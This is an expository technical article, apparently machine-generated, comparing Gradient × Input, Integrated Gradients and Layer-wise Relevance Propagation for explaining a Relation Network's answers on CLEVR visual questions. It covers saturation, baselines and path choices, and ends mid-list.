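# Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for explaining question-answering networks

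## Question-answering networks and what it means to attribute an answer

An attribution method assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction of a neural network. When the network answers questions about pictures, the features are the picture's pixels and the question's words. Suppose such a network receives a computer-generated scene of balls, blocks and cylinders with the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" and answers "metal". A person would look at the sphere and ignore most of the scene. The network may have relied on the same pixels or on something else in the picture, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

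Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are three widely used attribution methods. They often give different numbers for the same answer, and it is hard to establish which are right on an ordinary photograph. Some of the most careful comparisons therefore use synthetic scenes, where the program that draws the picture also records each object's position.

### The CLEVR questions

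The question about the cyan sphere comes from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). Their test set copies the format of an older one, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016), which was generated to find out what question-answering networks can and cannot do. CLEVR has 100,000 rendered images and about a million questions. Each scene holds three to ten objects on a plain grey surface. Each object is a small or large cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of eight colours, made of either shiny metal or matte rubber. Objects may partly hide one another, and the lights and camera shift a little from scene to scene.

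Each question has a functional program, a series of simple operations that a computer can run on the list of objects in the scene. For the cyan sphere, the program starts from all the objects, filters them by size, colour and shape, checks that exactly one is left and returns its material. Longer programs follow spatial relations such as "left of", compare two objects, count a set, or join two branches with "and" or "or". To make a question, the generator picks one of 90 templates, fills in the blanks, runs the program to get the correct answer and puts the question into English. A network for CLEVR is a classifier with 28 classes, one for each possible answer: the whole numbers from 0 to 10, yes and no, two sizes, eight colours, three shapes and two materials.

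The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around it. Johnson and colleagues balanced the answers within each template to make such shortcuts harder, but they could not rule out every shortcut, and they measured only one kind. In one of their scenes, the question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and both cubes are brown, so a network can answer correctly without finding the cylinder. If it does, an accurate account of its answer should leave the cylinder out, even if that looks odd to someone who has read the question.

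### The Relation Network

Most of these experiments use the Relation Network, which Santoro, Raposo and colleagues designed at DeepMind for questions that involve several objects at once (*A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, 2017). They did not release their code, so Arras, Osman and Samek rebuilt the model. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, gives the rebuilt model's layer sizes, and the numbers below follow from those sizes.

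The input image is 128 × 128 pixels with three colour channels, or 49,152 numbers between 0 and 1. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across the image and shrinks it in four layers to a 7 × 7 grid of cells with 24 numbers in each. Each cell summarises a patch of the image 31 pixels wide, and neighbouring patches overlap. Santoro and colleagues treat each cell as an "object" and tag it with its position in the grid, but a cell need not match a physical object. It may cover half a ball, two touching shapes, or bare background.

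Meanwhile an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words one after another, turns the question into a list of 128 numbers. The Relation Network proper then joins every cell with every cell, itself included, and attaches the question to each pair. With 49 cells that makes 2,401 pairs. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, processes each pair separately with the same weights. It has four layers of 256 units. The model adds up the 2,401 outputs, unit by unit, and passes the total through a three-layer classifier with one output per answer. In the notation of Santoro and colleagues,

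$$a = f_\phi\Big(\sum_{i,j} g_\theta(o_i, o_j, q)\Big),$$

where $o_i$ and $o_j$ are cells, $q$ is the encoded question, $g_\theta$ is the MLP for pairs and $f_\phi$ is the classifier.

The original model answered 95.5% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, the rebuilt one 93.3%, and people 92.6%. When CLEVR came out, the best model trained on only the images and questions scored 68.5%, and a network that received the question without the image scored 46.8%. The design also works on text. Santoro and colleagues tested it on the bAbI tasks, which are short stories followed by a question, and it solved 18 of the 20 using whole sentences as the objects. According to *Working Memory Networks* (2018), the design's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of objects.

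The sum over pairs makes attribution difficult. Each cell is in 97 of the 2,401 pairs, and a pixel can lie in up to four overlapping patches. A pixel on the cyan sphere can therefore affect the answer through several hundred pairs, most of which combine the sphere with a part of the scene irrelevant to the question.

### Why the question matters

Most tests of attribution methods have used image classifiers, which usually identify one main object per image. Arras, Osman and Samek argue that this is too easy. A classifier detects much the same features whichever class is being explained, and only its last layer weights them differently, so heatmaps for two classes can look alike even when the method is not at fault. In CLEVR, different questions about the same image can depend on different objects. For a scene of four objects, Santoro and colleagues contrast "What is the size of the brown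 sphere?", which concerns one object, with a question about whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metallic cylinder. Answering the second question requires finding the cylinder and comparing it with the other objects.

The Relation Network's layout makes the test even stricter. The network combines the question with the image features only after the CNN has finished, so the 7 × 7 grid is identical for every question about a given image. Any difference between the answers to two questions therefore arises in the layers above, and an attribution method has to carry that difference back through the CNN to the pixels. A method that loses it will highlight the same objects for both questions.

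Relational questions are also hard for networks to answer. On a simplified version of CLEVR with flat coloured shapes, Santoro and colleagues compared a CNN followed by a Relation Network with the same CNN followed by an MLP. The Relation Network scored above 94% on both relational and non-relational questions. The MLP matched it on non-relational questions but reached only 63% on relational ones. It makes little sense to look for the objects relevant to an answer that was close to a guess, which is one reason to test attribution on a model that can do the task.

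### Scores, relevances and heatmaps

The classifier outputs 28 raw scores, or logits, which a softmax turns into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the raw score of one answer, called the target score and written $f_c(x)$ for answer $c$ and input $x$. The probability is less convenient because it can rise when only the scores of other answers fall. Arras, Osman and Samek explain the answer the network gave, whether or not it was correct. One can also pick a different answer and ask which parts of the image supported it.

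Each method gives feature $i$ a number called its relevance, $R_i$. A positive relevance marks evidence for the answer and a negative one marks evidence against it, although some variants produce only positive values. Each pixel has three relevances, one per colour channel, and each word has 32, one for each number in its encoding. These are added up within each pixel or word so that the result can be shown as a heatmap.

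Completeness is the property that the relevances add up to the target score, or to the difference between the target score and the score of some reference input:

$$\sum_i R_i = f_c(x) \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_i R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x').$$

Completeness makes each relevance a share of a known total, but the shares can still be wrong. For example, a method could assign the whole score to one corner of the image and be complete. Whether the shares are right depends on faithfulness, which is how well the relevances reflect what the network used. Samek and colleagues point out that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation, so faithfulness is also hard to define. They expect, however, that disturbing the features with high relevance should hurt the prediction.

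The most direct way to use that expectation is to remove one feature and measure how far the target score drops, which gives the feature's leave-one-out score. Samek and colleagues used a similar method, setting a feature to zero and recording the fall in the answer's probability. They did this for the words of CLEVR questions but not for the images, because running the network again for each of 16,384 pixels takes too much computation.

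Besides the computation they require, leave-one-out scores have the drawback that they can miss evidence the image contains twice. If the question is whether there is a cube and the scene has two, removing either cube may barely change the score, so both look irrelevant. Leave-one-out can also overcount features that matter only together. If the score is $x \cdot y$, with $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, removing either feature takes the score from 6 to 0. Each feature therefore gets a leave-one-out score of 6, and the two add up to twice the score they are meant to explain. Leave-one-out scores are thus not complete, but they are a useful check on other methods.

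### Sensitivity and contribution

There are two things one might want to know about a feature: how much the score would change if the feature changed slightly, and how much of the present score comes from it. Heatmaps of the two can look alike, and they are easy to confuse. A linear scorer keeps them apart. Let the score be a weighted sum of four features plus a constant of 0.3:

| Feature | Weight (sensitivity) | Value | Weight × value (contribution) |
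|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | −2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.8 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.9. A ranks first by sensitivity, with D close behind. B ranks first by contribution, and D contributes nothing because its value is zero. If A rises from 0.1 to 0.8, its contribution goes from 0.5 to 4 while its sensitivity stays at 5. Samek and colleagues object to sensitivity as an explanation because, in a linear model, it is the same for every input and so cannot explain an individual prediction.

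The contributions add up to 0.6, which is less than the score by the constant 0.3, which belongs to no feature. An input of all zeros also has a score of 0.3, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the two scores. This is why completeness comes in two forms. A contribution also always depends on what we take the absence of a feature to mean. Here it means a value of zero, which makes a pixel black, even though a black object can be present in an image.

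Papers use the terms for this distinction inconsistently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses "local" for methods that measure sensitivity and "global" for those that measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the same terms and recommends comparing the two kinds separately. But in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), a "local" method is one that gives the effects behind an individual prediction, and plain gradients do not qualify. In its regression example, the gradient gave each of three features with linear effects a relevance of about one, whatever the feature's value.

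A pixel's contribution is easy to compute in a linear model, but a deep network has no single weight between a pixel and an answer. The gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the pixel, acts as that weight only for very small changes to the input, and it can mislead badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients, gives the example of a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire rise.

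### Three methods and a shifting label

The three methods are different attempts to extend weight × value to networks of this kind. Gradient × Input replaces the weight with the gradient. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) traces it to papers by Denil and colleagues (2015) and Shrikumar and colleagues (2016). Integrated Gradients, from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. LRP, which Bach and colleagues published in 2015, distributes the target score backwards, one layer at a time, according to how much each neuron contributed to the layer above.

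All three methods aim to measure contribution, and the first version of the CLEVR study by Arras, Osman and Samek, from March 2020, called them all "decomposition-based". In 2025, Arras, Puri and colleagues used the term only for methods that split the logit itself additively among the parts of the model. They include LRP but exclude Gradient × Input, because they say gradient methods explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit. They also exclude Integrated Gradients. Arras and Samek worked on both papers, and the two excluded methods were reclassified without any change in how they work.

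The narrower definition is reasonable for Gradient × Input, whose relevances need not sum to any particular quantity when the network is nonlinear. It is less clearly reasonable for Integrated Gradients, which satisfies completeness, meaning that its relevances sum to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. This difference equals the logit if the baseline's score is zero. LRP relevances do not always sum to the full logit either, because the network's biases absorb some of the score during backward propagation. Arras, Puri and colleagues note in a footnote that the sum is exact only when all biases are set to zero.

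## Gradient × Input: a local linear estimate

Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's value by its gradient, so the relevance of feature $i$ is

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

where the partial derivative is the slope of the target score at the actual input $x$. A pixel with a value of 0.5 and a gradient of 4 gets a relevance of 2.

This product is a term in a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by a straight line with the same slope. With several features, the approximation at another input $x'$ is

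$$f_c(x') \approx f_c(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(x'_i - x_i).$$

If $x'$ is the same input with feature $i$ set to zero, the predicted drop in the score is $x_i \cdot \partial f_c / \partial x_i$, which is $R_i$. So Gradient × Input estimates the leave-one-out score, where removing a feature means setting it to zero. If $x'$ is all zeros, the predicted drop is the sum of all the relevances.

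Both estimates are exact for a linear model. If $f_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, the gradient is $w_i$ everywhere and the relevance is $w_i x_i$. The estimates may not be exact for a curved function. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the score is 9 and the gradient is 6, so the relevance is 18, twice the drop in score from setting $x$ to zero. For the earlier product $x \cdot y$, each relevance equals the leave-one-out score, $xy$, because the product is linear in each feature taken alone. The two relevances therefore add up to twice the score.

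The method needs one forward pass and one backward pass, whatever the number of features. For a CLEVR image, these passes give the relevances of all pixels and colour channels, while leave-one-out scores need a separate forward pass for every pixel. The backward pass is the same procedure used to train the network, so deep learning libraries already include it. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) calls gradient-based methods the fastest for this reason.

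### Origins in saliency maps

The method grew out of the saliency maps that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They too began with a linear scorer, but they measured a pixel's importance by the size of its weight and ignored the pixel's value. For a deep network, they took the absolute value of the gradient at the image and kept the largest of the three colour-channel values for each pixel. The map shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique for Bayesian classification in 2010.

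Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, multiplied the gradient by the input and gave the Taylor interpretation above. On small photographs, they judged the resulting heatmaps substantially better than saliency maps. They used Gradient × Input as a comparison for their main proposal, DeepLIFT, which measures how far each neuron's activation is from its activation on a reference input.

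With Gradient × Input, a better-looking heatmap is weak evidence of a better explanation. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that multiplying the gradient by the image can copy the image's structure into the heatmap. For example, a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the heatmap even if the gradient has none.

### Saturation

The best-known failure occurs where the score has stopped rising, as in the one-feature example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The function there is

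$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where the ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in these networks, passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The flat part begins at $x = 1$.

| $x$ | $f(x)$ | Gradient | Gradient × Input | Actual rise from $f(0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At $x = 2$ the method returns 0 instead of 1. The gradient is correct, since moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 would not change the output. The error comes from assuming the slope stays flat back to $x = 0$.

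In a deep network, the same problem can occur at any hidden ReLU, because an inactive unit passes no gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is 0.1 when both inputs are −1 and 0.5 when both are zero. The inputs of −1 lower the output by switching off a hidden unit, which makes both gradients, and therefore both relevances, zero. LSTM gates have a related problem, because their activation functions flatten out at high and low values, where the gradient is close to zero. The Relation Network encodes the question with an LSTM, so these problems can affect the relevances of words as well as pixels.

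Shrikumar and colleagues also tested the method on a network they had trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG, two short patterns planted among random letters. In the sequence they plotted, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while Gradient × Input missed GATA.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the objection more generally. Gradient methods poorly predict what happens when a word is masked to test its importance, because masking is a much larger change than the tiny one a gradient describes. But the paper also criticizes masking, because the masked text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. A mismatch between the two methods may therefore come from masking rather than from the gradient.

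### Noisy gradients

Even where the score is not flat, its slope at one point may be a poor predictor of its slope nearby. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), using networks simple enough to plot, with one input number, one output number and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

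They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. With ten layers, it is about 0.001. In residual networks, where shortcuts carry signals past some layers, the correlation can fall much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

The result applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training. They were studying why deep networks are hard to train, not heatmaps. The Relation Network has eleven layers and no shortcuts between a pixel and an answer, but because it is trained, we can't use the formula to estimate how noisy its gradients are.

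Experiments on trained classifiers provide more direct evidence. Smilkov and colleagues gradually added random noise to a photograph, too little for a person to notice, and tracked the gradients for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The classifier was right at every step, but the gradients fluctuated strongly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found that the gradient-based methods it tested, including Gradient × Input, were poor at predicting even whether a feature counted for or against the answer.

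SmoothGrad, the remedy proposed by Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, typically about 50. They inspected 200 images and found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. However, they had no ground truth to check the maps against, and they acknowledged that the network might be using the scattered pixels in the original maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, calls visual noise "a prevalent issue" but also cites work concluding that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. Averaging is also much slower than computing a single gradient, because 50 copies need 50 backward passes.

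### What the value zero stands for

A feature with a value of zero always gets zero relevance, however strongly the network responds to it. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the heatmap can never highlight the ball.

This is harmless where zero means absence. In the DNA experiment, each position has four inputs, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three, so the method returns the gradient for the letter that is there. Pixels have no such natural zero. Three studies that use MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, scale its pixels from 0 to 1, where 0 is black; from −1 to 1, where 0 is mid-grey; and from −0.42 to 2.82, where 0 is a very dark grey. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the wider problem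 that methods that compare an input with a constant baseline may overrate features far from the baseline's value and underrate those close to it.

For CLEVR, Arras and colleagues scaled the images to the range 0 to 1 but did not centre them around zero, because the Relation Network's batch normalisation layers recentre signals inside the network. The grey background therefore kept values well above zero. A background pixel with a value of 0.5 keeps half of its gradient, including any noise. Arras and colleagues expected that centring would have brought the background close to zero, removed most of its relevance and probably improved the method's results, but they did not test this.

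Such an improvement would be partly due to the background's colour, because centring would remove the background's relevance whether or not the network ignored it. Grey is also one of CLEVR's eight object colours, so the parts of a grey cube that match the background's shade would lose their relevance too.

### The input-shift argument

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this dependence on coding into a general objection. They trained a network on MNIST with pixels coded from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images coded from −1 to 0. The second network has the same weights. Only the biases of its first layer differ, and they cancel the shift exactly. If $m$ is the shift and $w$ a neuron's weights, the new bias is

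$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m.$$

Both networks give each image the same scores and gradients. The Gradient × Input heatmaps differ because each relevance changes by $m_i$ times the gradient. For example, a pixel with a value of 0.8 and a gradient of 2 has a relevance of 1.6 in the first coding. In the second, its value is −0.2 and its relevance is −0.4, so the method now treats the pixel as evidence against the answer instead of for it.

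Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift to produce a particular heatmap. They drew a cat, calculated the input shift that would make Gradient × Input reproduce the drawing, and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The heatmap for the digit then showed a cat. Integrated Gradients and one form of LRP failed the same test. Kindermans and colleagues concluded that attribution methods should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that a shift that doesn't affect the predictions shouldn't affect the heatmap.

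The main reply is that the two heatmaps measure different changes, so they should be expected to differ. MNIST digits are white on black. In the first coding zero is black, so a pixel's relevance estimates how much the score would drop if the pixel turned black. In the second coding zero is white, so the same formula estimates the effect of turning the pixel white. The cat appears for a similar reason. The shifted network's all-zero image, expressed in the original coding, is a faint negative of the cat pattern, and the heatmap compares the digit with that image.

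*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) uses a temperature example to illustrate that a feature's attribution should not depend on whether the model uses Celsius or Fahrenheit. Suppose a score rises by 3 per degree Celsius and the temperature is 20 °C. Gradient × Input gives 60. In Fahrenheit, the temperature is 68 and the slope is 5/3, so it gives about 113. The result is larger because 0 °F is a much colder reference than 0 °C. Subtracting the freezing point before multiplying keeps the reference the same, and the Fahrenheit result becomes (68 − 32) × 5/3 = 60. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states the same condition for baselines in general, requiring that attributions stay the same if the input, baseline and model all shift together.

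Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, tried this on images with Integrated Gradients. When the zero baseline moved with the shift, the heatmap stayed the same for a uniform shift but changed for a cross-shaped one. This is surprising, because the algebra holds for any shift that the biases cancel exactly. The biases possibly didn't cancel the cross because a convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position, so it can't cancel a shift that varies across the image. Kindermans and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fully connected network. The Relation Network begins with convolutions, so their cat-image shift would not work on it without a change to its architecture.

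I think the reply succeeds against the claim that the heatmaps are contradictory, but it makes users responsible for the baseline. Gradient × Input has no setting for it. The baseline is whatever input the preprocessing code maps to zero, so users choose one even if they never look at that code. Kindermans and colleagues worried most about audio and text, where a misleading heatmap would be harder to spot than in a picture of a cat.

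### Why the method remains in use

Gradient × Input is still a common point of comparison because it takes so little compute. It works on any network whose gradients can be computed, and the user doesn't have to choose propagation rules or a number of steps. For Integrated Gradients, Arras and colleagues started at 300 steps per image and used up to 30,000 when the result was not precise enough.

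Gradient × Input is sometimes a good estimate. On one small MNIST network, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* found it closer to leave-one-out scores than the other gradient-based methods were. In ReLU networks without biases, it gives the same attributions as the basic form of LRP and as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

Researchers still test Gradient × Input on language models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses it as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in tests that include reading-comprehension questions. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes it as computationally efficient, but warns that noise can build up when a model generates its answer one token at a time.

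## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients along a path from a baseline

Gradient × Input goes wrong when the slope at the input differs from the slope on the way there. Integrated Gradients takes the slope along the whole way. It starts from a baseline, an input chosen to carry no information, and changes every feature at a steady rate until the baseline has turned into the input. With a black baseline, for example, the picture brightens gradually from black to its normal exposure. If $x'$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way travelled, the relevance of feature $i$ is

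$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average gradient on the path, and the factor in front of it is the distance the feature travels. For the saturating function, on the way from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second:

$$R = (2 - 0)\left(\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0\right) = 1.$$

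This is the whole rise, which Gradient × Input missed. Integrated Gradients also avoids the double counting in the product $x \cdot y$ at $x = 2$, $y = 3$. From a baseline of zero, the gradient for $x$ grows from 0 to 3 and averages 1.5. Multiplying this average by $x = 2$ gives $x$ a relevance of 3. The relevance of $y$ is also 3, so the two add up to the score of 6.

### Why the relevances add up

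Completeness follows from treating the score on the path as a function of $\alpha$ alone. Let $g(\alpha) = f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the relevances. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$. Therefore

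$$\sum_i R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x').$$

The proof needs some care because a ReLU has no gradient at its kink. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* assumed only that the score is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase, a standard counterexample, is continuous and has a slope of zero almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1. Their own proof assumes that there is a limit on how steeply the score can change, which is true of common networks, and that the score has a gradient at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for $\max(x, y)$ on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the function has no gradient where $x = y$, which is true of every point on that path.

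### How many steps

In practice, software replaces the integral with a Riemann sum, an average over $m$ points on the path:

$$R_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

Each point requires a forward and a backward pass. For the saturating function, 5 steps give a relevance of 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96, compared with the exact value of 1.

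Completeness can be used to check this error, since the relevances should add up to a difference in scores that can be computed with two forward passes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of that difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM translation system because it was highly nonlinear. Arras and colleagues set a stricter limit, increasing the steps from 300 to as many as 30,000 until the relative error fell below 0.01, and dropped any question that still exceeded it. They also took the gradient at the middle of each step instead of the end.

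The check can miss errors that cancel. If one pixel's relevance is 0.1 too high and another's is 0.1 too low, the total is still right. Recomputing the heatmap with more steps and comparing the two heatmaps would reveal such errors.

### What counts as no information

Every relevance is a comparison with the baseline, so changing the baseline can change the heatmap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a score near zero, because the relevances then add up to roughly the answer's score. The baseline should also contain no signal. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero. If that photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, traces of it could appear in the heatmap.

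For images, the paper uses a black image as the baseline. Random noise contains no objects either, but a black baseline can give cleaner edges in the heatmap. The drawback, as with Gradient × Input, is that black pixels in the input get zero relevance, here because their values don't change along the path.

For text, a common baseline sets all the numbers that encode the words to zero, although no real word has this encoding. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend this choice because training tends to give unimportant words small encodings, so they treat all zeros as the limiting case of an unimportant word.

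When the input is a picture and a question about it, the user must decide which of the two to blank out in the baseline. In the CLEVR experiments, the baseline keeps the question and blanks the picture, so the relevances divide up what the picture added to the score. If the question is blanked instead, they divide up what the question added.

Removing a text does not always remove its effect. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024) tested this on MonoBERT, a network that takes a search query and a passage together and classifies the passage as relevant or non-relevant. They wanted a baseline for a version of Integrated Gradients that scores neurons instead of words. On 1,000 inputs, they measured the gap between the probabilities of the two classes, which should be zero for a neutral baseline.

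| Input | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Original query and passage | 1 |
| Query replaced with padding or zeros | 1 |
| Query and passage replaced with zeros | 0.67 |
| Query and passage replaced with padding | 0.21 |

MonoBERT was still certain that the passage was relevant without the query. Integrated Gradients distributes the difference in output between the input and the baseline, so if the baseline leaves the output unchanged, the relevances sum to zero. An all-zero baseline was better but still far from neutral. Vast and colleagues chose a baseline made entirely of padding, although it was not fully neutral either.

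Another approach defines "no information" by the network's output. Tan's maximum entropy baseline is an input for which all answers are equally probable. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) builds on this idea by moving the input step by step until the prediction is as close as possible to uniform. This approach suits an image classifier better than a question-answering network, because someone who hears "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" without seeing the picture already knows that the answer is metal or rubber. Equal probabilities for all 28 CLEVR answers would mean knowing neither the picture nor the question.

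None of these definitions is correct for every purpose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the baseline as a modelling choice and argues that a study should report it along with the heatmap.

### Black against grey on CLEVR

The choice of baseline made a large difference on the Relation Network. Arras and colleagues tried three: a black image, the average of the training images, and a plain image in the average training colour. The last two are grey because CLEVR's background is grey. They used questions about a single object that the network had answered correctly, and compared each heatmap with a mask of that object's pixels using two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all relevance that falls inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in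 the mask.

| Baseline | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average colour | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The average image came close behind the average colour.

Part of the improvement comes from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is close to zero for the background when the baseline is grey. Like centring the images for Gradient × Input, this removes most of the background's relevance whatever the gradients are, and would work less well on a photograph with a varied background. The factor can't explain all of the improvement, though, because most of the objects differ from grey. A heatmap that only separated objects from background would spread its relevance over all the objects, but on average 71% fell on the object in the question.

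Arras and colleagues chose the baseline using the same masks they used to measure accuracy, so 0.71 is the best of three attempts. Ordinary photographs usually don't come with masks, so someone explaining an answer about one usually can't choose a baseline this way.

With the black baseline, Integrated Gradients also did poorly compared with Gradient × Input, even though both methods compare the image with black and Integrated Gradients used at least 300 times as many gradients. The best variant of Gradient × Input reached a mass accuracy of 0.43. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because many of its gradients came from images unlike any the network was trained on.

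### Images the network never saw

On the path from black to a CLEVR scene, every image before the last is a darkened copy of the scene. The lighting in the training images varied only a little, so training did not ensure that the network's gradients would be meaningful for a nearly black image. With a grey baseline, the path passes through faded copies, which are also unlike the training images, although the background keeps its usual brightness. With text, the points on the path are mixtures of a word's encoding and the baseline's, and in general they match no word.

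Sundararajan, Taly and Yan criticised a rival method, the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders. They suspected that it would cause artefacts because the half-switched inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. The same objection applies to the path used by Integrated Gradients. Martino and Tschiatschek add that the score often changes quickly near the baseline and then levels off, so a few steps supply most of the useful gradient and the rest contribute mainly noise.

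One remedy is to average the results from several baselines. With both a black and a white baseline, a black pixel can get relevance from the white one. Another version uses images from the training set as baselines. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* explains that completeness still holds, so the relevances add up to the difference between the input's score and the baselines' average score. A path from a training image starts at an input the network was trained on, but the images midway along it are still blends of two scenes.

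*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws its baselines from the path itself. If the baselines are spread evenly, a fraction $\alpha$ of them lie before the point $\alpha$, so the gradient at that point gets a weight of $\alpha$. Gradients at images close to the real one therefore get more weight than those at images close to black.

The path can also be curved. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several such methods, including Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, and Guided Integrated Gradients, which first moves the features with the smallest gradients. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) trains a generative model on the images and follows the shortest path through the images the model can produce, so its heatmaps depend on both the classifier and the generator. In *Using the Path of Least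 Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), the path depends on the classifier's geometry.

The gains are hard to judge because any path satisfies completeness between its endpoints. On six image classifiers, Martino and Tschiatschek's method improved most clearly on Magnitude Aligned Scoring. It was only competitive with other methods on infidelity and tests that perturb the image.

### The argument for a straight line

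If the path can bend, there has to be some reason to prefer a straight one. For a general path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the relevance is

$$R_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

and the result can depend heavily on $\gamma$. Take the product $x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If $x_1$ moves first, nothing happens until $x_2$ moves, so $x_2$ gets the whole score of 1. If $x_2$ moves first, $x_1$ gets it all. The straight path gives each feature ½.

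*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defends the straight path in two steps. It first claims that only path methods satisfy four conditions together:

- completeness;
- implementation invariance, meaning that networks computing the same function get the same relevances;
- zero relevance for any feature the function does not depend on;
- linearity, meaning that a weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their relevances.

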